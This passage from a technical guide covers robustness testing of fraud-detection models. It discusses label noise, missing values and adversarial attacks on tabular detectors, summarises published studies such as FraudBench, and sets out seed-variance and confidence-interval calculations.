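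F1 can still fall if the threshold stays fixed, because every score is lower. The result also assumes that the model learns the underlying risk equally well from fewer labelled frauds, which is optimistic when there are few to begin with.

Assuming a constant η is also optimistic. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) treats hidden fraud as an error that depends on the company and its neighbours in the network. Bourazas and colleagues simulated a case in which the least suspicious frauds go unrecorded first. A tester can run two versions at the same η, one that hides frauds at random and one that hides the least suspicious frauds.

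It is hard to estimate the right level from the labels alone. In simulations with random hiding and a true η of 0.333, the full model of Bourazas and colleagues gave an average estimate of 0.187. Fully investigating a random sample of cases that had passed would give a better estimate.

Unrecorded frauds in the test set also distort F1. In the running example, suppose 20 of the 100 frauds are unrecorded and the detector catches 16 of them. These 16 count as false alarms, so TP falls from 80 to 64, FP rises from 40 to 56, and the measured F1 is 128 / (128 + 56 + 16) = 0.640 instead of 0.727. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that cleaning the training labels did not improve the model, and attributes this partly to the same errors in the test labels and partly to the small number of labels corrected, under 1% of the data.

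### Why 10% noise and 10% missing values are not equal

Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, tested eight models on data about heart disease, income and bank marketing. In one test they blanked 25% or 50% of the entries, and for models that need complete records they filled the gaps with the training median or most common category. In the other they added noise of half an SD to 25% or 50% of the numerical entries. Every model lost more ROC-AUC from missing values than from noise at the same percentage. At 50%, logistic regression lost 0.093 from missing values and 0.041 from noise.

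Filling missing values with the mean and adding noise change the inputs by different amounts. Replacing a value with the feature's mean moves it by its full distance from the mean, and the average squared distance is one SD squared. Adding noise with half the feature's SD produces an average squared change a quarter as large.

| Perturbation | Mean squared change (SD²) | Square root (SD) |
|---|---|---|
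| 10% of entries missing, filled with the mean | 0.10 × 1 = 0.100 | 0.32 |
| Noise of 0.5 SD on 10% of entries | 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0.16 |
| Noise of 0.1 SD on every entry | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The label "10% noise" could describe either of the last two rows. To match 10% missing values, the noise on every entry would need an SD of 0.32. In general, a missing share *m* corresponds to noise with an SD of √*m*.

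Matching displacement makes the changes to the inputs comparable, but not the damage they do. By this calculation, Zhao and Welsch's 50% noise should match 12.5% missing values, but for logistic regression it did about as much damage as 25% missing values (0.041 against 0.039).

Some perturbation types share no common scale. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, feature noise of 0.15 in the training data had little effect, but replacing the noise with 1% of randomly injected attack data cut the local outlier factor detector's F1 from 0.876 to about 0.398.

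Operators are usually better off basing levels on observed error rates. If the merchant field is empty in 2% of records in a normal week and was empty in 12% during the worst outage on record, levels of 0, 2%, 12%, 30% and 60% would cover ordinary conditions, the worst known case and two cases beyond it. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses severities of 1, 3 and 5 for mild, moderate and severe corruption. Operators can compare labels like these with a live error rate only if the actual amounts are listed beside them.

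### Three test designs

The same perturbation answers a different question depending on whether it affects the training data, the test data or both.

| Design | Training data | Test data | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | Clean | Perturbed | What happens to an installed detector when its data get worse? |
| Retrained detector | Perturbed | Perturbed | How well can a detector adapt to worse data? |
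| Contaminated training | Perturbed | Clean | What do errors in past data cost later? |

Zhao and Welsch used the frozen design, in which everything the detector learned from the training data has to stay fixed, including the medians that fill in missing values and the standard deviations that scale features. Heidrich and colleagues used the second design, retraining their classifiers after deleting links.

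A retrained detector can learn to recognise the perturbation itself. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested loan-default models with every combination of clean and attacked training and test data. A model trained on clean loans had an F1 for defaults of 0.630 on clean test loans and 0.569 on loans altered by a fixed-size attack. When training and test loans had undergone the same kind of attack, ROC-AUC improved. According to the study, the attack moved some features by a constant amount, and the model learned to recognise this shift, which made the altered defaults easier to separate. A retrained detector that does better than its own baseline may therefore be relying on an artefact of the test procedure.

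Training on bad labels can also raise the F1 of a model that flags few cases, simply by making it flag more. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) swapped 30% or 50% of the labels, and some models scored a higher F1 than after clean training. After clean training, its support vector classifier had a recall of 0.093 and an F1 of 0.165. The published rates imply that about 21% of cases were positive, so flagging half of all cases at random would give an F1 of about 0.30.

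### Recomputing derived features

Some inputs, such as a cardholder's average spending, are calculated from other records. The tester should introduce each error at the step where it would arise and rerun every later step.

Suppose a cardholder usually spends £30 and now spends £90, so the ratio of the payment to the average is 3. An error that doubles only the new amount raises the ratio to 6, but a currency error that doubles every amount, past and present, leaves it at 3. Changing the amount without updating the ratio would therefore misrepresent the first error. Likewise, moving all timestamps by an hour changes the hour of day but not the gaps between payments.

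The same applies to network features after the tester deletes links, as in the test by Heidrich and colleagues. The exception is a fault in the derived feature itself. For example, if the nightly job that updates the averages fails, the raw payments are still correct, so the tester should alter only the averages.

### A procedure

1. State the type, the unit, the affected features and whether the change applies to frauds, genuine cases or both. Choose levels from observed error rates where these exist, and from matched displacement otherwise.

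2. Include level zero and at least four levels above it. With only two, the point where a detector breaks is hard to find. The support vector classifier of Heidrich and colleagues lost 0.062 of F1 over the first 25% of links and 0.254 over the next 25%, and the sharp fall could have begun anywhere between.

3. Create each perturbed test set once and give it to all detectors. Zhao and Welsch did this in each of their 1,000 repeats, so no model got an easier set of gaps than another.

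4. Nest the levels, so that each one keeps the changes of the last and adds more. For missing values, draw one random number between 0 and 1 for every entry and blank the entry if its number is below the level. An entry with the number 0.07 disappears at 10% and stays missing at 30%, while one with 0.22 disappears only at 30%. For noise, draw εⱼ once and multiply it by each level. For links, put them in random order once and delete from the top.

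5. Run level zero through the perturbation code. Its F1 should equal the baseline exactly. If it does not, the code is changing something else, perhaps by rounding amounts or filling gaps in a new way.

6. Push one level until the detector fails. If every entry is missing, all records look the same and the detector can only flag everything or nothing, which in the running example gives an F1 of 0.020 or 0. A higher score means that some feature escaped the perturbation. This level is a check on the code and need not be realistic.

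7. Report the share of entries, links or labels that actually changed.

### Levels in published fraud studies

*Simple Perturbations Subvert Ethereum Phishing Transactions Detection* (2024) used 23,472 transactions from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, 7,483 of them phishing. Adding a fixed percentage to every transaction value cut a random forest's phishing F1 from 0.99 to 0.03, while changing each value by a random percentage left it at 0.99. The study does not report the size of either percentage, so we cannot tell which kind of change lowers F1 more at the same level.

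Time shifts had a more gradual effect on phishing F1:

| Shift | Random forest | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 5 minutes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 15 minutes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 30 minutes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 1 hour | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 24 hours | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

In the published table for transaction values, the phishing results are under the heading for benign transactions. The table lists the forest's recall after the uniform change as 1 for phishing and 0.02 for benign transactions, which would mean the forest flagged almost everything. But it flagged only 119 transactions. At a precision of 0.96, about 114 of these were phishing, or 1.5% of all phishing transactions, so 0.02 must be the recall for phishing.

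The table for time shifts has a different error. It lists 7,974 flagged transactions for the forest at every shift, although recall falls from 0.97 to 0.86. At a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.98, the forest would flag about 6,570 transactions.

The baselines are also doubtful. The counts add up to all 23,472 transactions, and the study describes a split into training and test data only for its other data set, so it probably tested the classifiers on transactions they were trained on. If so, part of the drop occurs because the altered transactions no longer match memorised records, and the classifiers might have misclassified a new transaction even without the change. The study reports no seeds or SDs. The forest flagged 7,669 unaltered transactions in one table and 7,764 in another, which suggests that the study did not use the same trained model throughout.

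In *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks*, a 2024 conference paper, Wu, Liu and colleagues altered between 0% and 25% of the frauds in steps of five percentage points. For medical insurance claims, they gave the selected frauds values typical of genuine claims and linked them to genuine providers. They made these changes before training, so the results do not show how the changes would affect an already trained detector.

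The paper's own model passes the level-zero check, with the same macro F1 at 0% as in a separate comparison on unaltered data (0.696 on the insurance claims). But several other models' scores rise and fall as the level increases. On the claims, a standard graph network scored 0.601, 0.535, 0.569, 0.607, 0.506 and 0.579. Without standard deviations, a reader cannot tell whether the attack or chance caused the changes. The levels also stop too early to be informative on Amazon reviewers, the paper's other data set. No model lost more than 0.031 of macro F1 there between 0% and 25%, so the test hardly separates robust models from fragile ones.

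Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, tested a detector that learns only from accounts assumed to be genuine. It flags accounts that do not fit their neighbours in the network, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of genuine accounts. Bayram and Cordy contaminated both the training data and the data used to set the threshold with known frauds. The lowest contamination level above zero adds each available fraud once, and the 5% and 10% levels repeat the same frauds. The results below are for Ethereum wallets and an attack in which phishing wallets link themselves to the ten best-connected genuine ones.

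| Fraud in the pool | False-positive rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% | 80.5% |
| 0.8% | 4.3% | 85.6% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 39.0% |

The study does not report F1, but its ROC-AUC stayed at 0.99 throughout. This and the falling false-positive rate suggest that the added frauds mainly raised the threshold. Three other attacks remained fully detectable on the same data. On a set of Reddit users, the 10% level made almost no difference to this attack (66.0% against 65.5%).

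Bayram and Cordy refitted the detector for the 0% contamination level on the same smaller share of the data as for the other levels. In their main benchmark, the detector caught 96.8% of the same attacks. If they had used that figure as the baseline, the loss at 10% contamination would have been 57.8 percentage points instead of 41.5.

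## How should robustness be measured when fraudsters choose the changes?

Testing with random noise measures how much performance a detector typically loses when errors disturb its data, but fraudsters look for the changes that help them most. To measure the effect of deliberate changes, a tester runs a program that tries many changes to each fraud, up to a fixed limit called the budget, and keeps the one that lowers the fraud score most. Researchers call this search an attack, and its result is closer to the worst case than to the average.

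A deliberate search can lower a fraud's score much more than random noise of similar size. Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of 100 scaled features, each with a weight of 0.02, and a fraud scores 0.62 against a threshold of 0.5. Independent noise of 0.1 SD on every feature changes the score with an SD of only 0.02 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.02, because the changes mostly cancel out. The fraud would pass only if the noise lowered its score by six SDs. A search that can move each feature by up to 0.1 SD pushes them all in the harmful direction and lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.20, to 0.42, so the fraud passes. With *d* equally weighted features, the search moves the score √*d* times as far as one SD of the noise does. A robustness curve that stays flat under noise is therefore weak evidence that a detector can resist attacks, especially if it has hundreds of features.

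The search may also miss harmful changes. When it fails to get a fraud past the detector, a better search might still succeed, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, treats attack results as an upper bound on robustness. A successful search proves that a harmful change exists.

### From attack success to F1

Testers often alter only the frauds, since genuine customers are not trying to avoid detection. With a frozen threshold, the number of false alarms then stays the same, and F1 depends on the success rate *s*, the share of previously caught frauds that now get through:

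F1 = 2TP(1 − s) / (TP(1 − s) + frauds + FP)

In the running example, the detector catches 80 of 100 frauds and raises 40 false alarms. If fraudsters evade detection in 25% of the caught cases (the success rate), the detector catches only 60 frauds and F1 falls from 0.727 to 0.600.

In *The Feature-Space Illusion*, Frankart, Simonetto and Cordy (2026) attacked seven graph neural networks that detect fraud on Ethereum. Their attacker could change features only by making real transactions, which cost money. Against GATv2, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring account, 78.4% of attacks succeeded with only two or three transactions. Against GraphSAGE, which combines a sample of neighbours, 85.2% of attacks failed. If the same success rates applied to the running example, F1 would fall to 0.220 at GATv2's rate and 0.655 at GraphSAGE's.

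Testing every detector on the same altered test set is fair for random perturbations but not for attacks, because a change that fools one detector may not affect another. The search for changes that fool a detector has to be run again for each detector and each seed. Otherwise, the detectors that the search did not target will look more robust than they are.

### Valid records and fields an attacker controls

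An attack on tabular data can easily produce a record that no bank would accept. Some rules concern a single field, such as a positive amount or a valid card type. Others link several fields. In the Lending Club loan data used by Zeng and colleagues, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, and the monthly instalment has to follow from the loan amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

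instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but doesn't change the instalment, the two no longer match, and a simple check could reject the record before it reaches the model. A valid change would also lower the instalment to $315.54.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, finds that attacks which ignore such rules often produce unrealistic records. Thirteen of the studies it covers try to keep records valid mostly by using generative models, which imitate the patterns in real data. These models can still produce invalid records, and the review cites a report that up to 99% of generated samples broke the rules.

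Fraudsters cannot produce every valid record. Borrowers can misstate their income or ask for a different loan amount, but they cannot edit their credit-bureau records. The tester therefore also needs a list of the fields an attacker controls.

### Filtering afterwards or enforcing the rules during the search

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to measure how much these choices matter. They used four data sets: European card payments, IEEE-CIS online payments, Lending Club loans and Sparkov, which contains simulated card payments. They tested a neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, and the main attack could change each scaled feature by at most 0.1.

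They compared four protocols with the same trained models and budget:

- **Unconstrained:** the search ignores the rules.
- **Filtered:** the search ignores the rules, and a checker then discards invalid records.
- **Rules built in:** after each step, the search repairs the record, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- **Rules and control:** the search also leaves alone every field that the attacker does not control.

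The table gives the results for the neural network. A "valid flip" is a record that satisfies all the rules and whose classification changes under attack. The counts are averages over the seeds.

| Protocol | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: valid flips | IEEE-CIS: PR-AUC | IEEE-CIS: valid flips | Sparkov: PR-AUC | Sparkov: valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – | 0.626 | – |
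| Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 | 0.005 | 0.0 |
| Filtered | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 | 0.626 | 0.0 |
| Rules built in | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.440 | 17.0 |
| Rules and control | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.501 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who only filtered out invalid records after the attack would find about four successful attacks and might call the model safe. A search that follows the rules from the start finds 2,832 against the same model, or about 11% of the test loans. An attack that changes the loan amount, interest rate and instalment separately will almost never satisfy the instalment formula, whatever detector it faces. Filtering therefore measures how efficiently one attack produces valid records rather than how well the detector resists an attacker who knows the rules.

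Restricting the attacker to fewer fields raised the number of valid flips from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3, but hardly changed how many records flipped in total. With only the rules built in, 73.2% of flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same as under the strictest protocol. More flips were valid under the restriction because it kept the search away from fields where it had been breaking rules that the repair step did not cover.

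On IEEE-CIS, the restriction had the opposite effect and cut valid flips from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model relies largely on fields that the attacker cannot change. A detector that is fragile in theory can therefore be fairly safe in practice, provided that the tester has correctly identified the fields an attacker can change.

### What PR-AUC and flips each miss

The study prefers PR-AUC to accuracy because fraud is rare, but on the loan data all three harmful protocols have the same PR-AUC, 0.105. When a fifth of the loans default, the lowest possible PR-AUC is about 0.11, which a model gets if it ranks every default below every repaid loan. The scores were already about as low as possible, so they could not reflect differences in the number of valid attacks.

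The European card data show the reverse. The attack lowered the neural network's mean PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any classifications, so F1 at the model's own threshold would not have dropped.

Flip counts do not translate directly into F1 either. They include any record whose classification changes, so a missed fraud and a false alarm on a genuine payment each count as one flip. A tester who wants F1 has to report the two separately.

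### How the protocol changes the ranking

To compare all three model families, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. On IEEE-CIS, the order of the models reversed:

| Model | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |

The neural network is the most robust model under the first protocol and the least robust under the second. The ensemble replaced XGBoost in first place on the loan data, but XGBoost stayed first on the other two data sets.

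This is good evidence that the protocol can determine which model ranks first, but the filtered column probably doesn't measure robustness. In the main attack on IEEE-CIS, practically no altered record was valid, so the filter should have left almost nothing to score. Yet the filtered PR-AUC was 0.433, exactly the score without an attack. On the loan data, 0.2% of the records still broke the rules after filtering. Both results suggest that the code replaced each discarded record with the original. If so, the filtered ranking is mostly a ranking on clean data. Square Attack did not run with the rules built in, so the study does not show which model family best resists an attacker who follows the rules.

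The benchmark has other limits. Zeng and colleagues used a 10% subsample of each data set and tested on a fifth of that. This leaves about ten frauds in each test set for the European card data, which helps explain why those results varied widely between seeds. The splits are also static and ignore the order of payments, so they cannot show how fraudsters adapt over time.

The budget does not represent a cost in money. Like noise scaled by a single SD, it allows the same change to a £5 payment as to a £5,000 one. It also seems to rule out any change of category when the rules are built in. The data have a column for each card type, with a 1 for the card's own type and a 0 for the others. The attack can lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but the repair step then picks the column with the largest value, which is still the original card type.

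### Budgets based on cost, and changes that spread

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), from the fraud detection company Feedzai, had earlier used a budget closer to a fraudster's real costs. The researchers interviewed fraud experts and rated the cost of each kind of change from 0 to 100. Disguising the network was rated 3, disguising the location 4, changing the time of a payment up to 18, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a completely different card 49. The researchers describe these values as illustrative, but the scale lets a tester compare very different changes and include changes of category.

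Their attacks altered only raw fields, and the program then updated the features derived from them. Suppose payments on a card total 1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the attacker lowers that payment to 50, the hourly total has to fall to 1,150.

Changing a derived feature directly is harder because its value depends on other payments. To raise a card's count of payments in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, the attacker would have to move several other payments into that period, and each move would alter further features. Changing a payment's time can also alter which payments count toward a total. Recalculating the affected features exactly at every step of a search was too slow, so Melo and colleagues trained small models to estimate the new values and discarded the features that these models predicted badly.

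They tested a LightGBM model, another sum of decision trees, on about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraud. The score was the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%. Moderate attacks lowered it by about 30%, and very strong ones reduced the model to random guessing. Adversarial training, which adds altered frauds to the training data, labelled as fraud, prevented most of this loss. But it also lowered the score on unaltered data by 4% to 7%, so a report has to show results with and without attacks.

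### How much the attacker knows

Most real fraudsters cannot inspect a bank's model. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters by simulating attackers who knew nothing about the detector, knew its features and retraining schedule, or had a complete copy of it. These attackers also poisoned the training data, because the detector was retrained every one or two weeks and any fraud it had missed was added to the new training set as a genuine transfer.

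Each simulation followed 30 victims for two months, and the results are averages of three simulations. When the attacker had no or partial knowledge, the detectors flagged at least one fraud for between 53% and 91% of victims. Knowing the features and schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage. With full knowledge, the detection rate was necessarily 0%, because the attacker submitted only transfers that an exact copy of the detector had already passed. The amount stolen is more informative in that case.

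The table shows the amounts for the most aggressive of three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | F1 before attack | False-positive rate | Stolen, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning (random forest plus anomaly detector) | 0.205 | 9.4% | €62,549 | €279,612 |
| Random forest | 0.252 | 7.3% | €65,107 | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | 0.324 | 4.9% | €238,913 | €871,092 |
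| XGBoost | 0.326 | 5.0% | €264,530 | €468,046 |
| Neural network | 0.341 | 4.6% | €273,443 | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | 0.345 | 4.4% | €349,876 | €1,029,231 |

Against an attacker with no knowledge, the detectors with the highest F1 lost the most money. The two that lost the least also raised the most false alarms, and a detector that flags more payments of every kind is harder to evade, so this result does not mean that a high F1 makes a detector fragile. A fair comparison would first set all six detectors to the same false-positive rate.

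The same caution applies to the study's defence, which adds artificial disguised frauds to the training data. With the XGBoost detector, it reduced theft to zero in four of the six tests where fraudsters had limited knowledge. Where they had full knowledge, it reduced theft by 18% to 84%, depending on the detector. But it also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, and with the active-learning detector it sometimes increased losses. Two existing defences, one based on anomaly detection and the other on adversarial training designed for images, did not consistently help.

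The attacker trained on earlier data from the same Italian bank, which probably made the attacks more effective than an outsider's would be. Most of the frauds used for training and for the baseline F1 scores were synthetic, so those scores may not hold for real fraud.

### Was the attack strong enough?

When an attack fails, either the detector is robust or the search was poor. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost on the European card data, and its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions. They do not state a budget for HopSkipJump, so larger changes may explain part of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only the Square Attack result would have called the model robust. On the loan data, the scores under the two attacks were similar (0.179 and 0.185), although HopSkipJump was run with only one seed.

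Several checks can reveal a weak attack. They come mainly from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021). The second paper studies attacks that fail for reasons unrelated to the detector.

1. **Compare the search with random changes.** Within the same budget, the search should succeed more often. Two of the search methods that Melo and colleagues tried failed this check at all but the largest budget, losing to 500 random attempts per fraud. A third, which compared every possible field before each change, beat random search at nearly every budget.

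2. **Increase the budget.** The success rate should never fall. With no limit and every field open to change, it should reach 100%, because the search can turn a fraud into a copy of a genuine payment. This check has to run without the list of controllable fields, since an attacker who cannot alter the decisive field may fail for a good reason.

3. **Double the number of steps.** If more frauds get through, the search had stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues cite two flawed evaluations that used only 7 and 10 steps. The main attack in FraudBench also used ten, and the study reports no longer run. This matters little on the loan data, where the attack had already pushed PR-AUC to its floor, but the 4.3 valid flips on IEEE-CIS could be an underestimate.

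4. **Check that the search has a direction to follow.** Many attacks use the gradient, the slope of the score as each feature changes. In a tree model such as XGBoost, the score is flat between the points where the trees split, so the slope is zero and the attack goes nowhere. Zeng and colleagues therefore do not count gradient results for XGBoost as evidence of robustness.

5. **Check which record the code returns.** Pintor and colleagues found that four widely used software libraries returned the last record an attack had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

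6. **Attack a detector that is known to be weak.** If the attack fails there too, the fault is in the attack.

A defence also needs testing against attacks it wasn't trained on. In FraudBench, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on attacked loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended network's score on clean loans. But the training and test examples came from the same kind of attack, with the same size of change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that testing this way is likely to overestimate robustness.

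Even an attack that passes every check may miss changes that would get a fraud past the detector, so it helps to run several attacks and count a fraud as caught only if the detector catches it under all of them. *TabularBench*, a general benchmark for deep-learning models on tabular data, uses an ensemble of gradient and search attacks. Suppose two attacks on the running example each get 20 of the 80 caught frauds past the detector, and eight of those frauds are the same. Each attack alone lowers F1 to 0.600. Together they get 32 frauds through, which leaves 48 caught and an F1 of 96 / (96 + 52 + 40) = 0.511. Averaging the two separate F1 scores would still give 0.600 and hide the additional loss.

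## Which randomness should the seeds cover, and how many seeds are enough?

The spread of F1 across seeds reflects only the random choices that changed from one seed to the next. In a perturbation test, a seed can control any of these:

| Source | What can change from seed to seed |
|---|---|
| Subsample | Which records of a large data set the tester uses at all |
| Data split | Which cases go into the training, validation and test sets |
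| Training | A neural network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, or the rows and columns used for each decision tree |
| Tuning | Which model settings a random search tries |
| Perturbation draw | Which entries go missing, or how much noise each value gets |

If a tester trains XGBoost under ten seeds on one fixed split, and every tree uses all the rows and columns, training involves no randomness. All ten runs give the same F1, so the SD is 0, even though another split would have given a different F1. A description such as "ten seeds, each with new starting weights and new missing entries, on one split" lets readers see which variation the SD leaves out.

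The same seed does not always reproduce a run. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) got different results from different graphics processors and software versions. On one of their five tasks, the results varied even with every seed fixed. Running one seed twice is a quick way to check whether results vary under a fixed seed.

### How much each source contributes

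Bouthillier and colleagues trained deep-learning models to classify images and text, outline objects in photographs and predict how protein fragments bind. They varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each source in training and 20 complete searches for each tuning method. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Starting weights usually caused less than half as much, and data order and tuning each caused about as much as starting weights. The sources interact, so their variances do not add up to the total.

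None of those tasks involved fraud. A closer case is *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a Wells Fargo study whose data include a million home mortgages, 1% of which ran into trouble. The researchers trained each model with 50 training seeds on one split, then with one training seed on 50 splits. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest ROC-AUC.

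| Model | Range over 50 splits | Range over 50 training seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0187 | 0.0096 |
| Random forest | 0.0181 | 0.0011 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0177 | 0.0028 |
| XGBoost | 0.0170 | 0.0037 |

XGBoost's median ROC-AUC was only 0.0027 higher than gradient boosting's, so testing the two on different splits could easily have reversed their order. Raste and colleagues recommend using the same splits for all models. On another of their data sets, which covers bicycle rentals, splits that were easy for one model were easy for all.

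A new split changes the training and test data together, so these ranges do not show which of the two matters more. Some evidence suggests that the test data do. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the SD from resampling was close to the value expected from the size of the test set alone. When Raste and colleagues raised the test share from 10% to 40% on house-price data, XGBoost's range of mean squared error over splits fell from 0.0616 to 0.0273. This is about the expected fall, since four times as many test cases should roughly halve the sampling noise. The range over training seeds changed much less, from 0.0103 to 0.0082.

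More recently, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) found the opposite balance between sources of variation in agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds. Most of the variation between seeds came from real differences between the trained agents, so evaluating each agent three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed to detect a five-percentage-point gap only from 43 to 36. The size of each source of variation depends on the task, so a tester has to measure it for the detector in question.

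### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The SD describes how much single runs differ. The *standard error* describes how precisely *n* runs locate the mean:

standard error = SD / √n

The usual 95% confidence interval, as given in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), is

mean ± t × SD / √n

where *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. It is large when there are few seeds, because the SD is then itself uncertain. For an SD of 0.03, the intervals are:

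| Seeds | t | Standard error | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.005 | 0.011 |

In the running example, detector A had an F1 of 0.600 ± 0.030 over three seeds with 30% of entries missing. The interval for its mean runs from 0.525 to 0.675. Three seeds give an even less precise estimate of the SD. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured SD of 0.030 is compatible with a true SD between 0.016 and 0.19. With ten seeds, that range narrows to 0.021–0.055.

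These are intervals for a mean F1. An interval for the drop uses the drop within each seed and is often narrower.

### One seed for everything, or a crossed design

If each seed controls both the training and which entries are missing, the SD across seeds includes variation from both, but it doesn't show how much comes from each. If the tester uses the same draw of the perturbation for every seed, as Heidrich and colleagues did when they deleted links, the SD excludes variation from the perturbation.

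A *crossed design* separates the two. The tester trains the detector under several seeds and tests each resulting detector on the same perturbation draws. Extra draws on a frozen detector take little compute because they need no new training. In the invented grid below, draw 1 is the one from the running example.

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed 1 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
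| Training seed 2 | 0.630 | 0.642 | 0.618 | 0.630 |
| Training seed 3 | 0.570 | 0.579 | 0.561 | 0.570 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.600 |

The row means have an SD of 0.030 and the column means an SD of 0.012. Each cell also has a remainder that the rows and columns don't explain, equal to its F1 minus its row mean minus its column mean plus the overall mean. For seed 1 and draw 2, the remainder is 0.615 − 0.600 − 0.612 + 0.600 = 0.003. It is 0.003 or −0.003 in four cells and zero in the others. The squared remainders sum to 0.000036, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives a remainder variance of 0.000009.

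Each row mean still contains a third of that remainder variance, and so does each column mean. Subtracting it gives the variance from each source:

- Training: 0.030² − 0.000009/3 = 0.000897
- Perturbation draw: 0.012² − 0.000009/3 = 0.000141
- Remainder: 0.000009

Training thus accounts for 86% of the variance of a single run. With *S* training seeds and *D* draws, the standard error of the overall mean is

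√(training/S + draw/D + remainder/(S × D))

which is 0.019 here. Treating the nine scores as independent would give 0.009, half the correct value, because the grid contains only three trained detectors. The formula also shows where more work would pay off. Doubling the training seeds to six lowers the standard error to 0.014, while doubling the draws lowers it only to 0.018.

Three runs, each using a single seed for all the randomness, would have had almost the same standard error, 0.019, so the crossed design adds little precision here. Its advantage is that it shows which source of randomness to sample more. With only three rows and columns, the variance estimates for each source are rough, and some can be negative, which testers usually count as zero.

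A tester who only needs a reliable mean can use one seed to vary every source of randomness in a run. Bouthillier and colleagues compared designs that tuned the model once with full repetitions, which tuned it again for every run. With up to 100 runs that changed only the starting weights, the mean was at best as precise as one from two full repetitions. When the runs changed everything except the tuning, the mean was as precise as one from between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred runs took 21 hours when the model was tuned once and 1,070 hours when it was tuned for every run.

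### Ten frauds in the test set

In the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, the test set is the weak point for the European card data. They took a 10% subsample and tested on 20% of it, which left only about ten of the 492 frauds to test on. The table compares the neural network's PR-AUC, without any attack, on this and their other data sets. The counts are calculated from the published sizes and fraud rates.

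| Data set | Frauds or defaults in the test set | PR-AUC over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| European cards | about 10 | 0.683 ± 0.189 |
| Sparkov | about 160 | 0.626 ± 0.033 |
| IEEE-CIS | about 410 | 0.433 ± 0.033 |
| Lending Club | about 5,400 | 0.308 ± 0.003 |

For the European cards, the 95% interval for the mean PR-AUC is 0.683 ± 0.470, or 0.21 to 1.15, although PR-AUC cannot exceed 1. The attack lowered the mean by 0.085, a change too small to distinguish from chance by comparing two such means. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three seeds may be too few for this data set. Each of their seeds has its own split, so the SD reflects both the choice of cases and the randomness of training. Some of the variation probably also comes from training on only about 30 frauds.

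The effect of the test set alone is easiest to see for recall. If a detector catches a share *r* of frauds in general and the test set contains *P* of them, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(r(1 − r) / P)

At a recall of 0.7, the standard error of recall is 0.145 for 10 frauds, 0.046 for 100 and 0.0145 for 1,000. The formula assumes that the frauds are independent. If many of them come from one stolen card or one gang, the detector tends to catch or miss them together, and the real standard error is larger.

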